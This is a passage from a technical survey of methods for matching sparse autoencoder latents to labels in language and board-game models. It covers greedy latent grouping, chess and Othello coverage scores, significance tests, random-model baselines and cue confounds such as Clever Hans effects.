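| Latent | Fires on | F1 for the label | F1 for the residual after choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.80 | 0 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 0.67 | 0 |
| C | 5, 6, 9 | 0.44 | 0.80 |

A and B have the highest individual scores, but B fires on no items that A misses, so together they still fire only on items 1 to 4 and have an F1 of 0.80. Matching pursuit also picks A first, which leaves items 5 and 6 in the residual. C is the best latent for those two items. A and C together fire on items 1 to 6 and on item 9, so their precision is 6/7, their recall is 1 and their F1 is 0.92. The procedure then stops because the residual is empty and no further latent can improve the F1.

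The table uses F1 for simplicity, but Klotz and colleagues recommend $\beta = 0.5$, which favors precision and leads to the same choices here. Combining latents with OR can only add firings, so later latents can make up for an early latent's low recall but can't correct its false positives. In a test on 312 attributes of birds, choosing latents by F1 gave good scores with one latent, but adding more soon stopped helping. Lower values of $\beta$ needed larger groups but usually ended with higher scores. With up to 20 latents allowed, half of the attributes used five or fewer. Klotz and colleagues suspect that the SAE had not properly learned the few attributes that needed more than ten. Their default maximum is three latents.

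Each choice is the best one at the time, but the final group may not be the best possible. If there were a fourth latent, D, that fired on items 3 to 6, A and D together would match the label perfectly. D would tie with A at the start, and if the tie went to A, D would score only 0.67 on the residual because half of its firings are on items that A already covers. C scores 0.80, so the procedure would still end with A and C. Scoring on the residual counts a second firing on a covered item as an error, although it doesn't make the group's match any worse. Checking every possible group would avoid this, but the number of groups grows too quickly for that to be practical.

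A more basic limit is that OR works only when each latent covers part of the label. Klotz and colleagues motivate groups with the attribute "striped belly", which might be divided between a latent for stripes and a latent for bellies. That case needs AND. Suppose the stripe latent fires on 40 images and the belly latent on 50, and the label applies to exactly the 20 images on which both fire. Stripes alone have an F1 of 0.67, but joining the two latents by OR lowers it to 0.44. The procedure would stop after one latent and miss the perfect AND combination. (The paper's formula for the final score shows an AND sign, but the algorithm itself uses OR.)

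A probe that uses $k$ latents, as in the first-letter experiments, gives each latent a weight and can also count a firing as evidence against the label. This flexibility makes a high score less informative about the latents, since the probe learns from the labels how to combine them. An OR group has no weights to learn, but chance can still raise its score because a large dictionary offers many candidates at every step. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score that the same procedure gives for an untrained SAE.

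### The chess and Othello study

In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues used board games to compare a rule based on single latents with one based on groups of latents. They used two language models of the same design, with eight layers and activation vectors of 512 numbers. One was trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves, but linear probes could read the positions of the pieces from the models' activations. The moves determine the board at every point in a game, so a program can produce complete and correct labels.

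For chess, the main set had 768 labels, one for each combination of 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece. Othello had 128, for the two players' discs on each square. For each game, the researchers trained more than 500 SAEs, each with 4,096 or 8,192 latents, on the activations after layer 6. They only recorded activations right before White's turn, because the models represent pieces as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move.

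*Coverage* uses the best latent for each label. It is the mean of the best F1 scores over a set $G$ of labels:

$$\text{coverage} = \max_t \; \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_i \; F_1(i, t; g)$$

where $F_1(i, t; g)$ is the score of latent $i$ for label $g$ at threshold $t$, a fraction of the latent's highest activation. (The formula in the original paper lets each label have its own threshold, but the accompanying text describes choosing the threshold with the best overall score.)

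*Board reconstruction*, the measure from the previous section, pairs each label with the group of all latents that have a precision of at least 0.95 for it. It predicts that the label applies whenever any latent in the group fires, then scores the predicted boards by F1. This is an OR group built without the step-by-step selection, and it can be any size.

As baselines, the researchers trained SAEs on a model with random weights, and trained linear probes on the real model. The best scores for the piece-location labels were:

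| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on the random model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The gap between the first two rows shows that the latents depended on something the models had learned, and the gap between the last two shows that the SAEs failed to isolate information present in the activations. The chess scores exclude pieces on their starting squares, which are easy to predict. With this exclusion, an SAE on the model's first layer scored only 0.01 for reconstruction, so these easy predictions do not inflate the 0.85. A separate breakdown in the paper gives lower chess scores for the trained model, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, perhaps because it uses a different selection of SAEs.

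The Othello coverage scores are probably too low. According to *From States to Dynamics*, the scoring code adds up the results for 128 labels but divides by 192, because it also counts "empty" as a state of each square. This limits the score to 0.667. If the published 0.52 came from this code, the true mean F1 was about 0.78, and the random model's 0.27 would become about 0.41, which is no better than a latent that always fires. On average over a game, about 34 of the 64 squares hold a disc, so each player's discs cover about 27% of the board. A latent that always fires has an F1 of about 0.42 on a label that is true 27% of the time.

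### What the strategy labels add

Karvonen and colleagues also tested labels for chess situations that matter to a player. These are some of their results:

| Label | Coverage | Coverage, random model | Reconstruction | Linear probe F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Player can capture en passant | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Player still has a queen | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
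| Player can give check | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| A piece is pinned | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Player has a fork | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.68 |

The near-perfect score of the latent for "still has a queen" is weak evidence of a match, because the random model's SAE scored 0.93 on the same label. Players tend to lose their queens as the game goes on, so a latent that tracks the move number does well on this label. En passant, a special pawn capture that is possible only immediately after certain moves, is a much more convincing match. Even the linear probes did poorly on pins and forks. The model may not represent these situations along a single direction, in which case no SAE latent is likely to match them well.

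Coverage is higher than reconstruction for "can give check", pins and forks. For "can give check", one latent had an F1 of 0.54, but few latents reached a precision of 0.95, so there were few to combine for reconstruction.

### Why reconstruction can be high while coverage is low

For piece locations, reconstruction was much higher than coverage because many latents responded to combinations of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 with a white knight on f3. These latents therefore had high precision but low recall for each piece. Suppose the knight is on f3 in 100 positions, and ten latents each fire only on a different ten of them. The best single latent has a recall of 0.10 and an F1 of 0.18, while all ten together have an F1 of 1.

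Differences in averaging can widen the gap. Coverage gives every label equal weight, including rare ones such as a king in the opponent's corner. Reconstruction scores whole boards, so common piece locations dominate the score. If the latents perfectly detect one piece location that occurs in 990 positions and entirely miss another that occurs in 10, the mean F1 over the two labels is 0.50, but the F1 over all 1,000 occurrences is 0.995.

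High reconstruction with low coverage therefore means that the dictionary contains the information but divides it differently from the labels. An SAE that divided every piece location among dozens of latents could still reconstruct the board perfectly, but it wouldn't help someone looking for a single latent for a knight on f3.

### Later results with the two measures

Karvonen and colleagues hoped their measures would help compare SAEs, since the usual measures cover only sparsity and how well the SAE reconstructs the activations. In their tests, the SAEs with 8,192 latents scored higher than those with 4,096 on both board measures, although the usual measures showed no difference. Part of the gain in coverage could come from having twice as many latents to choose from for each label.

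Later comparisons of SAE designs gave mixed results. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced a design with nested dictionaries and found no significant difference between it and four other designs on the chess measures. All five had similar best scores, mostly at an L0 below 150. Above that, the new design did somewhat worse. *From States to Dynamics* compared eight designs on Othello at an L0 of roughly 180 to 260 and found reconstruction scores from 0.464 to 0.938. The two results are compatible because designs with similar best scores can differ widely at a fixed L0 that suits some of them better than others, and the games differed.

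The measures don't require an SAE, because they can be applied to any set of numbers a model computes. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, applied them directly to the neurons of chess models. Their design sends each token through only two of eight subnetworks and keeps most neurons at zero. It scored 0.428 on coverage and 0.840 on reconstruction, compared with 0.356 and 0.608 for an ordinary model with the same number of active parameters. An existing design with the same number of subnetworks had almost the same coverage, 0.424, but a reconstruction score of only 0.734, so the new design's advantage over it was almost entirely in what the neurons detected jointly. Several other designs meant to make neurons easier to interpret scored below the ordinary model on both measures.

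Yang and colleagues also found that widening an ordinary model's layers could raise its neurons' coverage to 0.53, compared with 0.45 for an SAE with 4,096 latents trained on a narrower model. The wider layer had 8,192 neurons, so again some of the advantage may come from having more candidates.

Researchers now also use board labels to choose which SAE to study. *Playing Dumb* (2026) trained SAEs on Maia-2, a chess model that imitates players of different strengths, with many dictionary sizes and sparsity settings. A low reconstruction error doesn't show that an SAE has captured anything about chess, so the study followed Karvonen and colleagues in comparing the SAEs on 29 properties of the position and 64 piece-location labels. It kept these labels separate from the ones in its main experiments, so that the choice of SAE could not favor the latents it would later test.

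## Comparing a match with chance and with untrained models

Every pairing rule picks the highest of many scores, some of which are high by chance. Researchers therefore need to know how good a match the same search would find if the latents and labels were unrelated. They also need to know whether the match depends on anything the SAE or the model learned in training.

### How many matches luck produces

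Suppose a collection has twenty equal groups of posts and a latent fires on three random posts. The second and third posts each have a 1 in 20 chance of being in the same group as the first, so all three are in the same group once in 400 times. When that happens, the latent has a precision of 1.00 for a group it has nothing to do with. Among 326 such latents, the number in the newsgroup experiment, about 0.8 would match a group perfectly. Among 65,536, the size of the SAE that *SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) applied to descriptions of clinical trials, about 164 would.

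The number of lucky matches falls quickly as the latents fire more often:

| Random firings per latent | Chance that all are in one group | Expected among 326 latents | Expected among 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 20 | 16 | 3,277 |
| 3 | 1 in 400 | 0.8 | 164 |
| 4 | 1 in 8,000 | 0.04 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 in 160,000 | 0.002 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 1 in 3,200,000 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |

The newsgroup matches can't be due to luck, because a typical latent there fired on about 188 posts. But in large SAEs, many latents rarely fire. Paulo and colleagues ran an SAE with about 131,000 latents on ten million tokens and found that 30% of the latents fired no more than 200 times, including 15% that never fired. A latent that fires 200 times in ten million tokens would fire only about twenty times in a labeled collection of one million tokens.

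The simplest remedy is to require a minimum number of firings. Six would be enough in this example, but the right number depends on the label's base rate. If a label covers half of the posts, six random firings will all land on posts with that label one time in 64. A minimum also removes factors that do detect something rare.

A threshold on F1 excludes most of these lucky matches, even without a minimum number of firings. If each group has 942 posts, a latent that fires on three posts in a group has a recall of 0.003 and an F1 of 0.006 for that group. Lucky matches are therefore mainly a problem for studies that rely on precision.

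### Significance tests for many pairs

A fixed minimum treats all labels alike, whereas the hypergeometric test takes the base rate into account. With $N$ items, $P$ of them labeled, $F$ firings and $TP$ hits, it gives the probability of at least that many hits if the firings were spread over the items at random:

$$p = \sum_{k=TP}^{\min(F,P)} \frac{\binom{P}{k}\binom{N-P}{F-k}}{\binom{N}{F}}$$

If a latent fires three times, each time on a label with a base rate of 5%, $p$ is about 1 in 8,000. But 326 latents and 20 labels make 6,520 pairs, so a match this strong could easily occur by luck.

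The Bonferroni correction divides the usual cut-off of 0.05 by the number of latent-label pairs. For 326 latents and 20 labels, this gives 0.0000077. A latent that fires on only three posts, all with the label, no longer passes, but one that fires on four such posts does. With 65,536 latents and the same 20 labels, it needs six. A latent that fires on ten posts, five of them with the label, has a precision ten times the base rate, but its $p$ of about 0.00006 is above even the cut-off for 326 latents.

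Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false match, which is stricter than necessary for someone who wants a list of hundreds. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of lucky matches among those reported. It sorts the $M$ values of $p$ from smallest to largest, finds the last rank $r$ at which

$$p_{(r)} \le \frac{r}{M}\,q$$

and accepts the first $r$ pairs. Setting $q$ to 0.05 keeps the expected share of lucky matches at or below 5%, provided the tests are independent or related in certain ways. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) argues that the usual ways of validating SAE latents, including correlation with labels, offer no such guarantee. It proposes knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the latents that imitate their correlations with one another but have no link of their own to the label. The number of copies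 that look like matches gives an estimate of how many real latents do so by luck.

These calculations assume that the items are independent, so when the items are tokens from the same few posts, the test should count posts instead of tokens.

A latent can have a very small $p$ and still be a poor detector. For example, a latent might fire on 1,000 newsgroup posts, 90 of which are among the 991 in sci.crypt, when about 53 would be expected by chance. This match passes the Bonferroni cut-off for 6,520 pairs, but its F1 is 0.09.

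### Shuffling the labels and repeating the search

Formulas become awkward when researchers also try several thresholds or combine latents into groups. Shuffling the labels handles all of this at once:

1. Run the complete search on the real labels and record the best score.
2. Shuffle the labels among the items and leave the latents' activations alone. If an item has several labels, move them together. If the items are tokens, move the labels of whole documents.
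3. Repeat the complete search, including the choice of thresholds, pairs and groups, and record the best score again.
4. Do this $B$ times, and count the number of times $b$ that the shuffled labels gave a score at least as high as the real one.
5. Compute $p = (1+b)/(1+B)$.

Repeating the complete search on shuffled labels matters because each extra choice raises their best score too. Jørgensen and Hansen tried nineteen thresholds per pair, so a full repeat would try all nineteen on the shuffled labels. If researchers rescore only the latent and threshold they chose on the real labels, they will greatly underestimate how often chance produces a score as high as the real one.

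Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, used a version of this test on a chatbot's answers to find latents that were more active in answers full of philosophical vocabulary than in recipes and car repair instructions. In each of 200 rounds, they divided the answers at random into sets of the original sizes and recorded the largest difference in average activation for any latent. The smallest possible $p$ is therefore 1/201, or about 0.005. That is small enough to test the single best latent, but a Bonferroni correction across thousands of pairs would require far more rounds.

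### Why the best score shrinks on new data

A latent picked for its high score usually scores lower on new data, even if the match is genuine. Suppose 1,000 latents all have a true precision of 0.50 for a label, and each fires on 20 posts in the sample. By luck, about 1.3 of them will fire on at least 17 posts that have the label, for a precision of 0.85 or more. Someone who reports the best latent will probably give its precision as 0.85, but if it fires on 20 new posts, only about ten should have the label.

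The reason is that a measured score $\hat{s}_i$ is partly the latent's true quality and partly luck, and picking the highest score favors latents with good luck. If each score is right on average, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i \hat{s}_i\Big] \ge \max_i \mathbb{E}[\hat{s}_i]$$

On average, the best measured score is therefore at least as high as the best latent's true score. The gap is large when there are many latents of similar quality and few firings, and small when one latent is far better than the rest.

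The remedy is to make every choice on one half of the data and report only the score on the other half. In the example with 65,536 latents, about 164 fired on three posts from the same group by chance. If each fires on three more random posts in the second half, the chance that all three come from the group already chosen is 1 in 8,000, so the expected number of chance matches falls from 164 to 0.02.

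*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) follows this rule for a model of particle physics data by ranking latents on a development set and scoring them again on a separate test set. Shen similarly tested descriptions written by a language model. A second language model, given only the description, had to identify the held-out passages on which the latent fired. For 1,772 of the 11,082 described latents (16%), its guesses reached a correlation of 0.7 with the actual firing. Luck in the first set of passages could explain some failures, but a vague description of a good latent would also fail.

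Held-out data can't reveal a confound that is present in both halves. Gordon Banks's signature would have passed this test easily.

### What random baselines rule out

Tests against chance establish that a latent and a label are related, but many uninteresting latents would pass them. Baselines with random parts show which stage of training the match depends on:

| Baseline | What stays | What is missing | Where a surviving match could come from |
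|---|---|---|---|
| Random latents with the original firing rates | Number of latents, firing rates and base rates | Any link between firing and content | Luck, or a very common label |
| SAE with random weights on the trained model | Everything the model learned | Everything the SAE learned | Information that many directions in the activations pick up |
| Trained SAE on a randomly initialized model | The input, the model's design and the SAE's training | Everything the model learned | The input itself |

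A latent with random weights fires when the activation vector points far enough in some arbitrary direction, so it doesn't fire at random. Such directions often pick out similar texts, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT. If such a latent happens to match a label, the match will hold up on new data, because it comes from the direction rather than the sample of posts. Held-out scoring therefore can't replace a comparison with random-weight latents.

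Each baseline needs the same number of latents and the same search as the real SAE. Simon and Zou, for instance, repeated their whole procedure on the shuffled protein model, including six settings per layer and the selection of the best SAE.

### Similar scores for trained and random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the last of these baselines to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the original models and on three kinds of random ones. For the first kind, they replaced all the weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance as the originals. For the second, they did the same but kept the learned embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. The third was the model before its first training step.

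They also included a control in which the trained model received a new random vector for every token. The same word therefore had a different vector each time it appeared, so no latent could respond consistently to it.

A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, working from texts that activated each latent. The researchers scored the descriptions mainly by *fuzzing*, a test from Paulo and colleagues. In this test, a language model reads the description and a text with some tokens marked, then judges whether the latent fires on the marked tokens. The score is the AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

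In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The trained and random scores were further apart in the smallest model, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

The similar scores don't mean that the latents were similar. In the random models, many fired on a single word or fragment, such as "trainers", "papers" or "lat". A description like "the word 'papers'" is easy to write and predicts the firing very well. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens:

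$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$, among the texts that activate it most. A latent that fires on only one token has $H = 0$. In the trained models, $H$ rose from layer to layer, but it stayed low in the random ones. Only the trained models had latents that fired on many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well.

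A simple calculation shows how a random model can preserve this much structure. Suppose an input $\mathbf{x}$ is a sum of a few active ingredients, where $\mathbf{z}$ records how strong each ingredient is and the columns of $D$ are their directions, plus some noise. Multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives

$$\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon} \quad\Rightarrow\quad W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z} + W\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

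The directions change, but the same few ingredients are active, so an SAE may still find them. Experiments with small artificial networks suggested that random layers can also make activations sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models. They claim only that a high average score for descriptions doesn't show that SAEs have captured what trained models have learned, not that SAEs fail to capture it.

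### Random parts inside the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and made parts of the SAE random instead. They began with artificial data, where they knew which directions an SAE should recover. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each data point from about 20 of them. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and counted a direction as recovered if a decoder column had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

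When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all among the most common. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for each input, recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another design, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of 3,200 despite explaining 67% of the variance.

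Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has a latent for any particular property, especially a rare one. However, the directions in this test were independent, so the percentages may differ for language models.

For the real language model Gemma 2 2B, the researchers compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines. The *frozen decoder* keeps random output directions throughout training. The *soft-frozen decoder* lets them move only slightly, to a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. The *frozen encoder* keeps random input weights, so that training can adjust only the firing threshold and the decoder. The table gives results for one design, BatchTopK, with 73,728 latents. The probing columns show how accurately a classifier predicts labels such as a text's language, topic or sentiment from the one or five most useful latents, where guessing scores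 0.50:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

Average accuracy for descriptions was also close, at 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder and 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that current scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful latents.

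For label matching, the frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline, because the encoder determines when a latent fires and was still trained in both frozen-decoder versions. With a frozen random encoder, one-latent accuracy was 0.14 above guessing, compared with 0.22 for the fully trained SAE. So about 60% of the gain over guessing required no learned encoder weights. Descriptions depended more on training the encoder, since only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 when it was frozen.

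The fully trained SAE still did significantly better at one-latent probing in 21 of 30 comparisons across two language models, three layers and two SAE designs, although each comparison rests on only three training runs. An accuracy of 0.64 is also much too low to call a match. The study shows that a modest score for the best of 73,728 latents means little, but it doesn't show that random latents produce F1 scores of 0.9.

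*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that these baselines aren't fully random, because they still train some of the SAE's parameters. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train all three baselines alongside it, repeat the training several times where possible, and report the gap separately for each score.

### Why labels can still separate trained from random models

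Heap and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the board-game study, where SAEs on a random model scored far below those on the trained one, and with InterPLM, where the shuffled model produced no Swiss-Prot matches. One difference is that Heap and colleagues scored each latent against a description written to fit it, so a latent for "papers" can get a perfect score. The other two studies used labels fixed in advance, and a latent for "papers" doesn't help match a label such as "knight on f3".

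*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, has the most direct evidence because it applied both kinds of score to the same SAEs. SAEs on trained and random versions of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model got only slightly different scores for descriptions, but those on the trained version were clearly better at predicting labels from a few latents.

A natural explanation is that an SAE can match a label without any learning by the model if the label is readable from the raw input, as a format or a word is. The hidden state of a game isn't readable in this way, because someone has to work it out from the moves. Karvonen and colleagues provide a test of this idea. They trained linear probes for many chess labels on both the trained and the random model, always at the full stop just before White's move:

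| Label | Probe F1, trained model | Probe F1, random model |
|---|---|---|
| Player may still castle | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Player still has a queen | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Player still has both bishops | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| A given piece is on a given square | 0.98 | 0.26 |
| Player can capture en passant | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The first three labels can be guessed from the move number, like the queen label earlier, and a random model has that information because it receives each token's position. Some of these scores may also just reflect high base rates. Piece locations and en passant require a record of the board, and the random model does badly on both, which is consistent with this explanation.

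The check label doesn't fit this pattern. In the model's input notation, a plus sign marks a move that gives check, and it appears only a few characters before the full stop where the probe is applied. Although the label can be read from the raw input, the probe on the random model scored 0.00. The probe may simply never have assigned such a rare label enough probability to predict it, but the SAE's best latent on the random model also reached only 0.13. A random model probably blends all the earlier characters together, so that one plus sign gets lost, whereas a trained model has learned to carry it forward.

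Latents from a random model can therefore match labels that follow from the current token or its position, but not every label that a reader could work out from the text. This also fits the *SAEBench* result. A text's language or topic is obvious from its words, but no single word determines it, so a latent that fires on one word has low recall.

Heap and colleagues suggest that chess and language also differ because meaningful properties of language tend to be rare, which suits an SAE, while useful chess concepts needn't be. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though, since en passant is rare and the random model still fails on it.

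### The early-layer control

A random model lacks even the simplest things a trained model learns, so it can miss shortcuts that a trained model has in its first layer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey from September 2026, describes a control for this from the chess study. It has three steps:

1. Train an SAE on the trained model's first layer, where linear probes find little information about the board, and score it in the same way as the SAE from the deeper layer.
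2. If it scores well, work out which items it could be getting right from surface information.
3. Remove those items and score both SAEs again.

In the chess study, Karvonen and colleagues rescored board reconstruction without the pieces still on their starting squares. The first-layer SAE's score fell from 0.52 to 0.01, while the best SAE from layer 6 scored 0.85. Linear probe scores on layer 6 fell only from 0.99 to 0.98 when the researchers left out both starting pieces and empty squares, so the remaining labels were still easy to read from the model's activations.

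The survey found no equivalent control in the language-model benchmarks it reviewed. For a label such as "written in French", one could remove the texts that a first-layer latent already identifies, perhaps from a common word like "est", and check whether the deeper latent still identifies the rest.

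## Finding out which cue a matched latent responds to

A latent can have the wrong name even if its match with a label beats chance, holds up on new items and disappears when the model is random. Those checks show only that the latent and the label go together. When a latent fires on nearly all the items with a label and on hardly any others, researchers usually want to conclude that it represents what the label describes. This inference fails when something else, a cue, accompanies the label throughout the data, because the latent may respond to the cue alone.

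### Why no score on the same data can separate label and cue

Precision, recall, F1, AUC and correlation all take the same two inputs, the latent's activations $a$ and a list $L$ of which items carry the label. Let $C$ be the list of which items contain the cue. If the cue appears on exactly the labeled items, the two lists are identical, so for any score $s$

$$C = L \quad\Rightarrow\quad s(a, C) = s(a, L)$$

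A cue and the labelled concept rarely overlap completely in practice, but the exceptions are easy to miss. Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts contain backtracking, in which a writer gives up one plan and tries another. The word "wait" appears in 97 of those texts and in 3 of the other 900. A latent that detects only the word has a precision, recall and F1 of 0.97 for backtracking. A latent that detects backtracking perfectly would score 1 on all three, but the two latents differ on only six texts, so a few missing labels or a slightly wrong threshold would hide the difference.

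A cue is a confound, or rival explanation, only if the cue and the label could occur one without the other. Arabic letters always accompany the label "Arabic script", but they are not a confound because they are what the label means.

Spelling is a common alternative explanation for a match. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examined SAE latents of Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, that another language model had already described. A latent described as "references to coffee" also fired on "coffin", because it responded to the token "coff". Another, described as being about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, fired on a photographer's exposure settings. A different coffee latent fired on German and Japanese translations of a passage about coffee, so it can't depend on the English spelling. These are single examples, but one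 well-chosen passage was enough to correct each of the two bad descriptions.

### Clever Hans effects in models trained without labels

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching for unintended gestures by its trainer or other people (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*). Its answers were right, so counting right answers could not reveal that it relied on gestures.

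The same paper looks for this effect in detectors that learn from pictures of faultless products and then flag defective ones. The researchers had pictures with the defective pixels marked. They computed how much each pixel contributed to a detector's output, compared the result with the marked defect, and defined

$$\text{Clever Hans score} = \text{detection accuracy} - \text{explanation accuracy}$$

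The Clever Hans score is detection accuracy (the AUC) minus explanation accuracy (the cosine similarity between the two maps of pixels). One detector had an AUC of 0.95 for bottles but an explanation accuracy of only 0.26, which gave it a score of 0.69. In one picture it ignored a large contamination at the center of the bottle and responded to fine details near the edge. The subtraction mixes two different scales, and a detector that used one corner of each defect would also get a high score, so the score is more useful for finding cases to inspect than for measuring how bad they are.

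In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) studied larger image models that learn without task labels. One was PubMedCLIP, which had learned from medical images and their captions. A classifier trained on its output detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with 88.6% accuracy. All the positive images came from a collection on GitHub, while most of the negative ones came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The classifier made no mistakes on the NIH images, but it wrongly labeled 10 of the 25 GitHub negatives (40%) as positive.

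To find out what PubMedCLIP relied on, the researchers analyzed why it treated two images as similar. The model turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $\Phi(x)$, and the similarity of two images is

$$\langle \Phi(x), \Phi(x') \rangle = \sum_k \Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x')$$

Their method, BiLRP, traces each number $\Phi_k$ back to the pixels of both images, multiplies the two resulting maps, and adds up the products over all $k$. This shows how much each pair of regions contributes to the similarity. In the two pairs of COVID-positive images they show, the similarity came from written annotations on the X-rays. The analysis did not need disease labels or a record of where the images came from.

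They applied the same method to three general image models. For two pictures of garbage trucks, CLIP relied on a logo in the corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the truck. For pictures of fish, all three relied on the people in the picture. The researchers then changed the test images so that these cues no longer helped, and compared the accuracy with that of a network of the same design trained with labels:

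| Model | Test | Original accuracy | Accuracy with the cue made useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | trucks, with a logo added to every image | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| Trained with labels | the same | 83.8% | 83.2% |
| CLIP | fish, only images with people | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | the same | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | the same | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | the same | 86.2% | 84.2% |

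The loss is clearest for CLIP on trucks and Barlow Twins on fish. The network trained with labels also lost 2 points on fish, so pictures with people may simply be harder. That could explain much of the drop for CLIP and SimCLR.

Improving how images are prepared can also reveal which cue a model uses. A simple defect detector that compared each picture with faultless ones had an F1 of 0.92, but its output depended partly on very fine detail unrelated to the defects. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures, which smooths out such detail, the detector's F1 fell to 0.80 and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%.

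These experiments concern whole representations, and the accuracies for trucks and fish come from classifiers trained with labels, so they don't show that any single latent had the wrong name. They do suggest that models pick up cues that help with their training objective. CLIP learns to match images with captions, so visible text is useful to it. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match different crops of one image, and a person in the center tends to remain in the crops. Pasted signatures were similarly useful to CorEx, which looks for redundancy.

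### Inserting tokens into ordinary text

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and several groups have looked for SAE latents that detect this reasoning. They usually compare latent activations on reasoning and ordinary text, then pick the latents that differ most. But reasoning text also contains more words such as "wait", "but" and "let". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the chosen latents respond to the reasoning or to such words.

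They ran 22 configurations, mostly combinations of a model, a layer and a dataset, on six language models. One reasoning dataset holds 1,000 hard mathematics problems and the other 6,000 questions on many subjects, all with written-out reasoning. The ordinary text came from the Pile, a large general collection. The researchers took 1,000 texts from each source, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded every latent's highest activation in each text. They then ranked the latents by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the average activations on reasoning and ordinary text, divided by their pooled standard deviation:

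$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{ordinary}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

In each configuration they kept up to 100 latents with the highest Cohen's $d$ and looked up the tokens and short phrases on which each latent was most active. They inserted a few of these into ordinary texts, for example three tokens at the start or scattered throughout. For each latent they tried eight ways of inserting tokens and kept the one with the largest effect, measured by Cohen's $d$ between texts with and without the insertion.

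The 14 main configurations had 100 latents each. Added together, their results are as follows. The last column translates $d$ into the probability that a text with the insertion activates the latent more than a text without it, assuming bell-shaped distributions:

| Effect of the insertion | Cohen's $d$ | Latents | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 614 (44%) | 0.71 or more |
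| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 167 (12%) | 0.64 to 0.71 |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 255 (18%) | 0.56 to 0.64 |
| Negligible | below 0.2, or not significant | 364 (26%) | – |

The paper's headline figure is that between 45% and 90% of latents respond to inserted tokens. This is the range across these configurations, and it includes small effects. Counting only large effects, the range is 23% to 66%. Results for three further models varied more. Between 43% and 83% of their latents showed some effect, but in the two models from the older Gemma 2 family, no more than 8% showed a large one.

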